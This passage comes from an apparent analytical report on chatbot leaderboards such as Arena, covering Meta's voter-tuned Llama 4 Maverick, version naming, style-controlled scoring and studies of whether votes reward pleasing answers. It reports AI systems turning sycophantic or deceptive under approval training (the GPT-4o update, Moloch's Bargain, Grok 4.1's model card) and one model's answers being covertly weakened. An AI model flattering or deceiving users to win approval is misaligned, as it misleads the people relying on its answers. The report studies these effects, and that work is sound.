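| More verbose | 0.97 |
| More bold and italics | 0.96 |
| More enthusiastic tone | 0.95 |
| Engages more actively with the user | 0.95 |
| More personal pronouns | 0.94 |
| Follows the requested format more strictly | −0.14 |
| More formal language | −0.37 |
| More concise | −0.75 |

A strength of 0.97 means that the experimental version gave the wordier answer in at least 97% of pairs. Two versions of one model rarely differ this consistently, and a reader could have told the Mavericks apart after a few answers. The Decoder also noticed frequent emoticons in the published battles.

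Strength measures how often the versions differed, not by how much, so a model that added one sentence to every answer could also score close to 1. The judge, Gemini, is also a language model with its own biases. When two of the researchers labelled 101 other pairs by hand without seeing its choices, Gemini agreed with them about nine times in ten. That is accurate enough for differences this large, but the small negative figure for following the requested format, which would mean the experimental version did this slightly worse, is less certain.

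Findeis and colleagues also measured which traits Arena's voters favoured in 10,000 English conversations from the summer of 2024. Structured formatting had a strength of 0.17, verbosity 0.16 and concision −0.09. If every pair counted, a strength of 0.16 would mean that the wordier answer won 58% of the time. Voters therefore had only a mild preference for wordier answers, but Meta's experimental version was wordier almost every time. This makes sense for a lab that wants votes, because the longer answer has a small advantage in each battle.

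Voters in the 2024 data also disliked avoidant answers and those that admitted uncertainty, and the experimental Maverick gave slightly fewer of both than the released version. The differences between the two versions therefore match voters' tastes on every trait that appears in both sets of published results. The match is less impressive than it sounds, because verbosity and concision are near opposites and avoidance often goes with admitting uncertainty. Enthusiasm, one of the largest differences between the two Mavericks, was not among the five traits that voters favoured most in 2024. Meta may have had newer information about what voters liked, or the enthusiasm may have been a side effect of the rest of the tuning.

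Llama 4 is the clearest known case of post-training aimed at voters. With GPT-4o, OpenAI trained on its own customers' choices, and success on Arena may have been a by-product. Meta could have defended Llama 4 in a similar way, and its reply to The Verge about a version optimised for chat comes close. But a lab that had built a better assistant by listening to users would normally want to release it. Meta released different weights, and its chief executive later used the tuned version as an example of how easily a lab can reach the top of the leaderboard.

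### What a name on the ranking stands for

Meta's two Mavericks had different weights, but a lab can also change a model's answers considerably without changing the weights. The 30 April 2026 version of Arena's policy lets a lab choose the system prompt for a public model under test. A prompt that asks for warmth, headings and plenty of examples could move a model some way towards the experimental Maverick's style. A developer who calls the same model with a different prompt would get different answers. A later version of the policy omits the sentence about system prompts but does not forbid them.

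Some labs also keep a separate version for conversation. Arena's changelog lists gpt-5.2, gpt-5.2-high and gpt-5.2-chat-latest-20260210 separately, so a claim about how "GPT-5.2" ranks is ambiguous. Between October 2025 and March 2026, Arena added at least five dated entries named amazon-nova-experimental-chat. The name resembles Meta's phrase, though this is no evidence that Amazon did what Meta did. Customers would still find it hard to tell from the name which Amazon product received the score.

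The same changelog records a small correction of this kind for xAI. Arena listed a model as grok-4-fast on 19 September 2025 and renamed it grok-4-fast-chat on 5 December, the day after adding a separate grok-4-fast-reasoning. The chat version's score had appeared under the general name for eleven weeks. Nothing suggests that xAI meant to mislead anyone, but the general name would have had much the same effect on readers.

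Reasoning models have an effort setting that controls how long they work before answering. In July 2026 Arena listed Claude Opus 5 twice, at "high" and at "max", and in September it added GPT-6 Astra to the text board at its maximum setting. Someone who uses a lower setting gets the same weights but may get worse answers. On the coding boards, some entries also list the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs its code. These labels are useful if people who report the ranking include them.

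Even the company that hosts a model can affect the model's score. Arena lists versions of the image model Seedream 4 separately when the hosting differs, and in August 2026 it replaced scores for two of Nvidia's Cosmos3 image models with scores from the models' native service. Al-Dahle's argument about faulty implementations was therefore reasonable in general, but it did not explain Meta's score.

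#### Routing and Claude Fable 5

A 2026 dispute over which model evaluators were testing concerned hidden limits on a model's answers, rather than tuning to please voters. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with classifiers that screened prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. At first, Anthropic deliberately weakened the model's answers to some flagged prompts without telling users, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage" and that it soon backed down. Anthropic then openly sent flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

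*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how this complicated testing. In Anthropic's apps, flagged prompts automatically fell back to Opus 4.8. Through the programming interface, Fable 5 refused them unless the tester had switched on the fallback. Artificial Analysis reported a blended score that included the fallback answers, with Opus 4.8 answering about 8% of the tasks. Vals AI, another testing firm, published one set of scores with the fallback and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

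Fable 5 scored 75.14% on Vals AI's overall index with the fallback and 74.92% without it. But on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, it scored 93.18% with the fallback, ranking second, and 55.56% without it, ranking 94th. Both GPQA scores are correct. The higher one measures what the whole service can do for a customer with the fallback, while the lower one measures how much of the test Fable 5 itself was allowed to answer and got right.

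Arena had a similar problem, because a voter with a biology question could have been judging Fable 5, Opus 4.8 or a refusal, depending on Arena's connection and settings. The ranked model also changed while it was ranked. A US export-control order took it offline within days of launch, and it returned on 1 July with a new safety filter, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

On 12 July Arena recalculated Fable 5's scores on the code, vision, document and search boards using only votes from 1 July onwards, which was right because the service had changed. The changelog entry does not mention the general text board, where Fable 5 had also been ranked since 10 June. If the text score still included votes from June, it combined votes on answers from before and after the change.

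#### Updates behind a fixed name

Many updates attract far less attention than Fable 5's return. In March 2025 Willison warned developers against relying on chatgpt-4o-latest because the model behind it tended to change without warning. OpenAI pointed that name at whichever version of GPT-4o it currently preferred. The Bradley-Terry model gives each name one fixed strength, so when the model behind a name changes, the score mixes the strengths of the different versions.

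Suppose a model with a true score of 1500 has collected 20,000 votes when its lab replaces it with a cheaper version worth 1470. After 5,000 more votes against similar opponents, the fitted score will be about

(20,000 × 1500 + 5,000 × 1470) / 25,000 = 1494.

The model people use is now 30 points worse, but its listed score has dropped by only six. The error also hurts labs that improve a model, because votes on the older version hold its score down. Dated names solve the problem when a lab provides them. In March 2026, for instance, Arena added a date to the name of an older version of xAI's image model and kept the plain name for the current one.

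### Arena's rules on version identity

In its statement on Llama 4, Arena promised to tighten its policy, and its April 2026 rules are much more specific. A model qualifies for the ranking if its weights are open, or if the public can use it through an API or a widely accessible service such as ChatGPT. Under several conditions, a lab can also have a model ranked shortly before its release.

The lab must announce publicly that the model will be available within two weeks of the score's publication. It must confirm in writing that the version on Arena is identical to the one it intends to release, and give Arena access for at least 30 days. If the lab misses the deadline, withdraws access early or releases something different, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. Arena's later wording also requires the release to be global.

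These rules would have made Meta's launch harder. The public could not download the experimental Maverick, so unless Meta offered it another way, it could have entered only as an early release. Meta would then have had to state in writing that the experimental model was identical to the one it planned to release, so it could not have relied on a different "interpretation".

But Arena already had a principle that should have prevented the problem. In its 2025 reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena maintained that it had always published results only for publicly available models, yet it had published the experimental version's score. Such a rule is of little use unless someone compares the ranked model with the released one, as users did in Meta's case. Arena's current policy provides for removal "if it is determined" that the versions differ, but it does not commit Arena to checking or assign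 the task to anyone else.

The written confirmation also covers only early releases. The policy does not require it from a lab that tests a private variant and releases a model afterwards, although votes from the private test may count towards the released model's preliminary score. The policy does not define "identical", so readers could disagree about whether the same weights with another system prompt, a lower effort setting or a new safety filter would pass.

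A lab could comply with the policy and still mislead people. It could offer a version tuned for voters through its API for 30 days, at a published price and with proper documentation, while its own app ran a different model. The ranked model would be public, but few people would use it. The policy does not require the lab to keep the model available or unchanged after the 30 days.

Arena could catch a substitution as large as Meta's by sending a few old prompts to the public version and comparing its answers with the ranked version's. If the two versions were the same, each would be equally likely to give the wordier answer, and the probability that the ranked version would do so on all ten of ten prompts would be only 1 in 1,024. The experimental Maverick would have given the wordier answer all ten times in about three out of four such tests. Subtler differences would take more prompts to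 detect. To distinguish a version that is wordier 55% of the time from an identical one, Arena would need about 400 prompts just to bring the margin of error down to the size of the difference.

Such a check would also need to be quick. Meta's score stood for three days before Arena issued a statement and for about six before the released version appeared in 32nd place. By then the launch coverage was over. The two-week allowance for early releases leaves even more time for publicity. Removing a model from the ranking is therefore a weak penalty for a lab that mainly wanted a good launch. If LeCun's account is right, the people responsible for Llama 4 suffered much more from Zuckerberg's reaction than from anything Arena did.

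## How style-controlled scoring works and what it misses

Meta's experimental Maverick wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers than the released version. Arena already had a correction for this, called style control, which estimates how much length and formatting affect votes and removes that effect from each model's score. Arena introduced it in August 2024, but only as an optional view of the ranking, so it did not affect the score that Meta advertised the following April.

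### What length and formatting do to votes

When people compare two chatbot answers, they usually vote for the longer one. For *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same Nvidia base model, then asked people at a conference and online to compare the results blind. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner, while Findeis and colleagues' figures imply about 58% for Arena in 2024. The difference may be because the agents' chatbots varied more in answer length than commercial models do, with one giving a median answer of only 61 tokens.

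Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that collects votes from people during ordinary conversations. In those votes, an answer 2,000 tokens longer than the competing answer won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%.

These figures don't establish that voters like length for its own sake. A longer answer often includes something useful that the shorter one left out, such as a second example or a warning, and better models may also write more. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) accounted for differences in model quality using about 137,000 French-language votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Their regression estimates a separate strength for each of 116 models, so it measures how the same model does when its answer has more of a feature, such as bold text, than usual.

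After Zilinskas and colleagues accounted for headers, lists, emojis and code blocks, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its opponent had 19% better odds of winning. Once they also accounted for length, readability, sentence structure and vocabulary, the figure was 11%, or about 18 points on the Arena scale. Greater length was associated with 8% better odds. Bold text mattered substantially less in multi-turn conversations, possibly because people who continue a conversation read more closely, though they may also differ from other users in unrecorded ways.

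A direct test needs answers with known faults. For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had a machine generate deliberately flawed answers, which crowd workers, experts and language models then judged. The raters preferred answers with factual errors to answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. A very short answer can also be useless, so this doesn't prove that raters generally prefer padding to accuracy.

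### The equation and its coefficients

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains how Arena makes the correction. For each battle, a program counts four features of both answers: tokens, headers, bold passages and list items. Models produce the last three with markdown, a simple notation that the chat page turns into formatted text. For each feature f, the program computes the difference between the answers as a share of their total,

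(f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B),

and rescales it so that one unit is one standard deviation across all battles. Dividing by the total makes the difference relative. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens are 0.02 apart before rescaling, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens are 0.33 apart, although the gap is 20 tokens both times.

The four rescaled differences, z₁ to z₄, then enter the Bradley-Terry formula beside the strengths a and b:

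P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)).

Each coefficient γ measures how strongly one feature is associated with winning, and is the same for all models. The fitting program estimates the strengths and the coefficients together, by maximum likelihood as before. The style-controlled ranking uses only the strengths, so it is in effect a forecast of how the models would do if their answers always had the same length and formatting.

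LMSYS published the coefficients for three versions of the fit. The last column below converts those from the full version into Arena points.

| Feature | Length only | Formatting only | All four | One standard deviation, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.267 | – | 0.249 | 43 points |
| List items | – | 0.111 | 0.031 | 5 points |
| Headers | – | 0.044 | 0.024 | 4 points |
| Bold | – | 0.056 | 0.019 | 3 points |

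Suppose models A and B are equally good, but A's answers are always one standard deviation longer, with the same formatting. The formula gives A a win probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.249), or 56.2%. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit would rate A 43 points higher, while a style-controlled fit would rate the two models equally.

If A instead wins 60% of the battles, the ordinary fit puts it 70 points ahead. Style control attributes 43 of those points to length and leaves a lead of 27, so A should win about 54% of the time against an opponent that writes as much as it does. The 43-point correction is larger than the gap between first and 22nd place on Arena's text board in November 2026.

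Length appears to matter far more than formatting, but part of this difference comes from how the fit divides the effect between them. Long answers tend to contain more headings and lists, so when LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists more than tripled because it also picked up some of the effect of length. Huang and colleagues had the same problem when they fitted Arena's four features to their own, much smaller, sets of votes. Their length coefficient rose from 0.169 in the first round to 0.394 in the second, while their bold coefficient fell from 0.223 to about zero. Yet the four coefficients added up to 0.68 in the first round and 0.73 in the second. The total correction for a long, heavily formatted answer is therefore steadier than the individual coefficients. For a model with an unusual style, such as short answers made up mostly of lists, the correction still depends on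 how the fit divides the effect.

#### Where the coefficients come from

The program has to estimate the effect of length from battles in which a model writes more or less than it usually does. If one model always wrote exactly twice as much as another, their battles wouldn't show whether it won because of length or quality. Arena then applies the estimate to lasting differences in length between models.

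This step can overcorrect or undercorrect for length. If a model writes more on questions it can answer well, its long answers win partly on content, so the length coefficient comes out too high and style control lowers wordy models' scores too much. If it instead rambles on questions it is likely to get wrong, its long answers do worse than their length would suggest, and style control lowers those scores too little.

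### Which models rose and fell

LMSYS began its post by asking why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, was so good, and why Claude ranked so low when people's experience suggested otherwise. As expected, style control lowered GPT-4o mini's rank and raised Claude's. The table gives overall ranks for these and some other models under the old system, which allowed ties.

| Model | Lab | No control | Length only | Formatting only | All four |
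|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | OpenAI | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | Google | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | OpenAI | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok 2 mini | xAI | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

OpenAI's chatgpt-4o-latest stayed first in every version. Five models that had tied for sixth ended up between 4th and 18th. The changes were sometimes larger on hard prompts, where Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th and GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th. LMSYS also described Llama 3.1 405B as rising substantially, but it ranked sixth overall with and without the full control and gained one place on hard prompts.

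Claude 3 Opus gained eight places from the formatting control and only two from the length control, even though length has a much larger coefficient. A model's correction depends on both the coefficient and how much its style differs from its opponents'. Presumably, Opus used much less formatting than its opponents, but its responses weren't much shorter.

The new order was closer to what many users believed, but this is only weak evidence that the method works, because that belief was LMSYS's reason for looking at style. A better test would use a measure of quality that did not influence the choice of features.

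Zilinskas and colleagues compared their adjusted French rankings with external benchmarks and found no good evidence that the adjustment brought the rankings closer to capability. The adjustment was large enough to matter, since with all the features included it moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, fell from 3rd to 24th when they controlled for formatting alone. The comparison is limited because benchmarks with answer keys miss much of what makes a chatbot useful. Still, if style control mainly removed a bias that hid the more capable models, one would expect the adjusted rankings to match the benchmarks somewhat better.

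Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings side by side. This seems right, because the difference between a model's two ranks is informative even when neither ranking is clearly the better measure. A reader who saw Mistral Large ranked 3rd on one list and 24th on the other would at least know that its position depended heavily on presentation.

### What Arena has changed since 2024

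Style control became the default view in May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues. From then on, anyone who quoted the text ranking without changing the settings was quoting scores corrected for style. In data up to late July 2025, LMArena found that the style coefficients, which estimate how much style influences votes, were fairly stable over time. This is to be expected, since voters see the same answers however LMArena calculates the scores.

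Arena does not use style control by default on every leaderboard. In August 2025, it switched its ranking of models that search the web back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, because response style affected those votes differently and the company wanted to study the difference first. A lab with models on both the search and text leaderboards could therefore gain from long answers only on the search leaderboard.

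In May 2026, Arena introduced corrections for position and same-company bias in converted one-model chats, also by adding terms to the regression. The position term is much easier to defend than a length term, because being on the left of the screen can't make an answer more helpful and removing its effect loses nothing of value. Most objections to style control arise because length, headings and lists can make an answer more helpful.

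### Removing quality along with length

When LMSYS introduced style control, it acknowledged that a written chain of reasoning may make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. The regression measures how strongly length is associated with winning, but it can't separate the advantage that comes from padding from the advantage that comes from the reasoning.

Scale AI's ranking also controls for loading time. Its users tended to prefer the slower answer. Scale AI suggests that people may take a longer wait as a sign of more thorough work, but acknowledges that something its regression leaves out could explain the preference. One possible explanation is that slower models often are more thorough. Reasoning takes time, and on hard prompts the versions of Claude that reason before answering beat the versions that do not. When Scale AI controlled for loading time alone, the reasoning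 version of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 2nd to 7th. If it was slow because it was working the problem out, that correction penalised it for what improved its answers. With all the controls applied, it fell only to 3rd.

In one case from the same report, the correction seems clearly fair. OpenAI's o3 often returned answers through the API without markdown, so voters saw plain text. Controlling for markdown alone raised o3 from 9th to 5th. A developer who will format the answers anyway should prefer the corrected rank, but someone who will read them as they arrive may reasonably prefer the uncorrected one, because unformatted text is harder to use.

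An experiment could separate much of this. Arena could randomly show voters an answer with or without its formatting, and the difference in win rates would be the effect of formatting alone. Length is harder to isolate because shortening an answer removes content. But Arena could randomly ask the same model for a brief or a full answer, which would measure the effect of the choice a lab faces. LMSYS said in 2024 that it looked forward to running randomised trials, but Arena's next study of style, eight months later, was again observational.

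### Tone, and other ways round the correction

Style control adjusts only for the features included in its equation. If a lab pads every answer with useless text until it is one standard deviation longer, its model should win more battles but keep about the same corrected score. The lab can still raise that score by making the answers more cheerful, because the equation doesn't include cheerfulness.

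Arena examined the effect of tone and emojis in April 2025, shortly after the Llama 4 episode. It had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sort the tone of each chatbot's replies into five levels, from very negative to very positive, ignoring the user's message. It then added tone and emoji count to the regression. In the adjusted ranking, Grok 3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick fell, and the plainer Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose.

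Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. Very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, and Arena attributes this to users who ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. When Arena removed the formatting features from the regression and kept only tone and emojis, a positive tone still had a strong effect.

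A 64% win rate corresponds to a 100-point lead, more than twice the 43 points associated with one standard deviation of length. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the win rates by tone don't adjust for which models were cheerful, and some of those models may also have been better. Emojis probably explain little of the effect, since one standard deviation more emojis was associated with only about 3% better odds of winning in the French data.

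Arena planned to add sentiment control to every category of its ranking, but its changelog, which starts in July 2025, has no entry for it. When Huang and colleagues reproduced Arena's style control in October 2026, they used the original four features. The default ranking therefore appears not to correct for tone or for other qualities, such as how confident an answer sounds and whether it flatters the user.

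Style control also misses vocabulary. Zilinskas and colleagues measured how many different words an answer uses within each stretch of 50, which hardly depends on the answer's length. One standard deviation more variety went with 17% better odds of winning, a stronger association than bold text had in the same fit. Variety could reflect richer content or merely fancier prose, and anyone who adds it to the ranking has to decide which, because they can't tell from the votes. Warmth requires a similar judgment, since it is padding in an answer about tax law but may be most of what matters to a user who has just lost a parent.

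In LMArena's defense, others can improve its method. It has published the code for the style-controlled ranking, and its public conversations include length and formatting counts. An outsider can control for another feature and see which models change rank. This is an advantage over rankings whose votes are private, though it works only for models in the public data, which are now old.

#### Earlier corrections in automatic benchmarks

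Using regression to remove the effect of length came from benchmarks that, like ArenaHard, use a machine judge. AlpacaEval, one of the best known, introduced a length-controlled score before Arena did, and Zilinskas and colleagues describe Arena's method as an adaptation of it. The two methods treat length differently. AlpacaEval divides the difference in tokens by its standard deviation, then compresses large values, so a gap of 20 tokens counts the same for two short answers as for two long ones.

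Length control did not solve the larger problem with machine judges. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that their preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of performance. Huang and colleagues, however, found that chat benchmarks with machine judges agreed with human voters better than other benchmarks did, with a rank correlation of 0.95 for one of them, WildBench. These findings are compatible because a machine judge can predict people's votes very well and still share their bias toward presentation.

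#### Whether labs changed their answers

If labs post-train for rank, their models' answers should have become shorter and plainer after the switch in May 2025, or at least stopped getting longer, and tone should have become relatively more important. Arena's public conversations can hardly settle this. The release of 140,000 covers April to July 2025, and two months after the switch is very little time for a lab to train and release a new model in response. A fair test would give the same prompts to each lab's models from before and well after the switch, and measure the length, formatting and tone of the answers. Price and customers' complaints could also explain shorter answers, so the clearest sign of an effect from the ranking would be a fall in the four controlled features while enthusiasm and emojis kept rising.

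Style control also leaves the votes unchanged, so a lab that trains a reward model on Arena's raw votes will still teach it that long answers win, unless the lab corrects for length itself. The second round of Huang and colleagues' experiment suggests what can happen. Each AI agent received the votes on its own chatbot and had three more days to train it, and some agents encouraged longer answers. The chatbot trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 61-token answers to a median of 508 tokens, and its style-controlled deficit against Nvidia's own version of the model shrank from 207 points to 35.

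The correction is meant to remove the effect of length, so at face value none of the 172-point gain comes from longer answers. Much of the gain may well be real, since 61 tokens is only about 45 words, too few for many questions. But the equation assumes that each equal step in relative length adds the same amount to the rating, which is doubtful for an eightfold increase. The benchmarks don't settle the question, because changes in benchmark results across the ten chatbots were unrelated to changes in human ratings.

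## Whether votes reward engaging answers over accurate ones

Length, headings and tone attract so much attention because of a larger worry that arena-style rankings reward answers for pleasing people rather than for being right. The worry combines three claims: that voters prefer pleasing answers to correct ones, that training on their votes makes a model more sycophantic (more likely to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests), and that labs accept this because they want a high rank. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others. Voters might favour flattery while labs correct for it, or a lab might release a flattering model for reasons unrelated to Arena.

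### How much accuracy counts in a vote

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, studied 128,317 English-language battles from Arena's public data for 2024 and 2025. They had a language model, GLM 5.2, score the factual accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10, then estimated how voters weigh accuracy against length, formatting, tone and other differences between models. In their model, each answer has a value to the voter, and unless the voter rejects both answers, the difference in value determines each one's chance of winning, as in the Bradley-Terry model. They assumed that a lower accuracy score never raises the value of an otherwise identical answer, and used the votes to estimate how much value an answer loses with each step below 10.

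The table converts their estimates into win rates for a voter with average tastes. The last column also uses their estimate that an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise identical one wins 60% of the time. Judging by the spread of lengths in the data, an answer one standard deviation longer is about three times as long.

| Accuracy score of the weaker answer | Perfect answer wins, equal length | Perfect answer wins, weaker answer about three times as long |
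|---|---|---|
| 9 | 53% | 44% |
| 7 | 57% | 48% |
| 5 | 62% | 53% |
| 3 | 79% | 71% |
| 1 | 95% | 92% |

In this analysis, accuracy affects the vote more than any other feature, but voters react mostly to gross errors. An answer with a perfect accuracy score has only a small advantage over one that scored 7, and extra length more than makes up for the difference.

Removing gross errors in post-training should win a lab many votes, but only about 15% of the answers in this data scored 3 or less for accuracy, and the leading models of late 2026 presumably make such errors less often. Once a model rarely makes them, further gains in accuracy win few extra votes. Raising every answer's accuracy score from 7 to 10 would add about 50 points to a model's Arena score, while tripling every answer's length would add about 68 before style control.

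Voters also differ in how much weight they give accuracy. The researchers estimate that 16% give it none, but this figure depends on their assumption that no voter prefers errors. Without that assumption, a model in which 10% of voters mildly prefer the less accurate answer fit the data equally well. Accuracy also counted for less on prompts where long, heavily formatted answers tend to win.

A positive tone raised an answer's win rate to only about 51% against an otherwise identical answer. This is far below Arena's unadjusted 64% for very positive answers against neutral ones, because Fradkin and colleagues compared each model's positive answers with its own less positive ones. If voters reward a model for being positive all the time, that effect would appear in the estimate for the model, not in the estimate for tone. Tentative hedging lowered an answer's win rate to about 47%.

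The accuracy scores contain errors. When the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore a sample, it put an estimated 81% of answers in the same band (low, middle or high) as GLM 5.2 had. Random errors in the scores would make accuracy seem to matter less than it does. The study also doesn't measure sycophancy, since none of its features records whether an answer agrees with the user. A fairly direct test would be to find the battles in Arena's public conversations where the user states a false belief and count how often the answer that corrects it wins.

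### How often experts disagree with voters

Experts can also check the votes by judging the same battles. The Berkeley students who rejudged Arena battles in Chiang and colleagues' study agreed with the voters 73% to 83% of the time. Agreement was lower in two related arenas. For *Search Arena* (2025), which compares models that search the web, three experts rejudged 100 votes and agreed with 68% of those that picked a winner, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. For *VisionArena* (2024), which covers questions about images, experts agreed with voters 72% of the time and with one another 77% of the time.

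Since doctoral students comparing the same two answers disagree almost a quarter of the time, many disagreements with voters must be matters of taste. *Search Arena* adds that only the person who wrote a prompt knows what they wanted from it. An expert who prefers the other answer may have misunderstood the request.

Surge AI was much harsher. It analysed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. One vote went to an answer that misplaced one of Dorothy's lines in *The Wizard of Oz*, and another to an answer that treated a 9-inch round cake pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area. Surge concludes that Arena's voters skim for two seconds and reward confidence, length and formatting over truth.

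The voters were plainly wrong in both examples, and there are probably thousands of similar errors. But the 52% disagreement rate is hard to interpret because Surge discloses little about its method. If Surge and the voters had always picked a winner, the rate would mean that the voters did slightly worse than a coin toss, which doesn't fit the other studies. Surge may have counted ties and votes against both answers, which raise disagreement between any two judges. With ties included, the experts in *VisionArena* disagreed with the voters 44% of the time and with one another 41% of the time. Compared with those rates, 52% is a poor result for the voters but not a scandalous one. Surge competes with Arena, so it also had a commercial interest in a bad result.

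Careless voting rewards an engaging style only if people who skim tend to pick the more impressive answer, as Surge supposes and as the figures on length suggest. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) distinguishes apathetic voters, who click more or less at random, from adversarial ones, who try to promote a particular model, and from people who vote arbitrarily because they can hardly tell two answers apart. Random clicks by themselves only pull all the scores closer together.

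The philosophers Landgrebe and Smith (2026) write in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that preference leaderboards seem to measure how persuasive an answer is to typical users. They cite Singh and colleagues' work on private testing and unequal data, but that work concerns how labs use Arena, not what persuades its voters. The votes support a milder conclusion, that voters notice large errors but often miss or forgive small ones.

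### What training on approval does to a model

#### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

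OpenAI combines several reward signals in reinforcement learning, and their relative weights shape the finished model. For this update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and so "likely" amplified the shift.

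OpenAI released the update after it did well on standard tests and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy to weigh against the good results, so it relied on the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release.

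OpenAI's admission that the thumbs signal may have contributed to the model's sycophancy is important evidence because the company knew what had gone into the training and had strong commercial reasons not to admit this. It is also evidence about what users prefer, since people in the trial liked a model that OpenAI soon had to withdraw. But OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish a comparison of the update with and without the thumbs signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the sycophancy came from that signal.

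The signal also came from ChatGPT, and Arena has no role in OpenAI's account. A ChatGPT user who gives a thumbs-up is rating one answer, often from a model that has access to their earlier conversations. An Arena voter compares answers from two unnamed models that have no information about the voter. Flattery may be easier to notice beside a plainer answer to the same question, and it may work better when the model has information about the user. If so, a reward model trained on Arena votes would encourage sycophancy less than one trained on ChatGPT ratings, though this is only a guess.

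#### Competing for a simulated audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when a model learns to win over an audience. Two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles, producing two versions of each. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different backgrounds, who gave their opinions and chose the version they preferred.

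El and Zou fine-tuned each model on the versions the majority had chosen. In a second method, they also trained the models to predict the audience's comments. The trained models then competed against the untrained ones on 1,024 new items per task, and GPT-4o checked the messages for deception and other harms. The table gives the results for deception under the second method.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
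|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six rows of El and Zou's results table, even though they had told the models to stay truthful. Harmful behaviour increased in nine out of ten cases across all their measures and both training methods. They call this trade of honesty for competitive success "Moloch's bargain".

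The size of the effect varies widely. It is clearest in Qwen's social media posts, where the number of deceptive posts rose from about 17 to 49 in 1,024. Llama's misleading sales pitches increased by about three, which could easily be chance. Llama's posts became more popular and less deceptive at the same time, so gaining popularity doesn't always require more deception. Under the simpler method, Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading while its sales hardly changed, which suggests that not all of the deception helped the models win.

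The paper's summary makes the trade-off between votes and accuracy look clearer than the detailed results do. For elections, it pairs a 4.9% gain in votes, which came from Llama, with a 22.3% increase in disinformation, which came from Qwen trained with a different method. That Qwen model gained only 2.4 points in votes.

The simulated audience saw the messages but not the source material, so it couldn't tell when a pitch departed from the product description. Arena's voters can look things up, even if many don't. One language model also played the whole audience, although El and Zou checked one result with humans, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. The experiment makes it plausible that training on approval encourages deception when the judges can't check the facts. It doesn't measure how strongly Arena's votes would encourage it, and persuading customers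 is a different task from answering questions.

### Whether labs accept sycophancy for the sake of rank

xAI's Grok 4.1, released on 17 November 2025, is a suggestive case. The launch post, *Grok 4.1* (2025), prominently featured the model's Arena ranking. The version that reasons before answering ranked first with a score of 1483, 31 points ahead of the best model from any other company, and the faster version ranked second with 1465. The previous model, Grok 4, had ranked 33rd. xAI said it had used reinforcement learning to improve style, personality, helpfulness and alignment, with other reasoning models as the reward models.

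The same day, xAI published its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), which reports test results comparing the new model with Grok 4 on sycophancy and dishonesty.

| Measure | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1, reasoning | Grok 4.1, faster version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 7% | 19% | 23% |
| Dishonesty rate | 43% | 49% | 46% |

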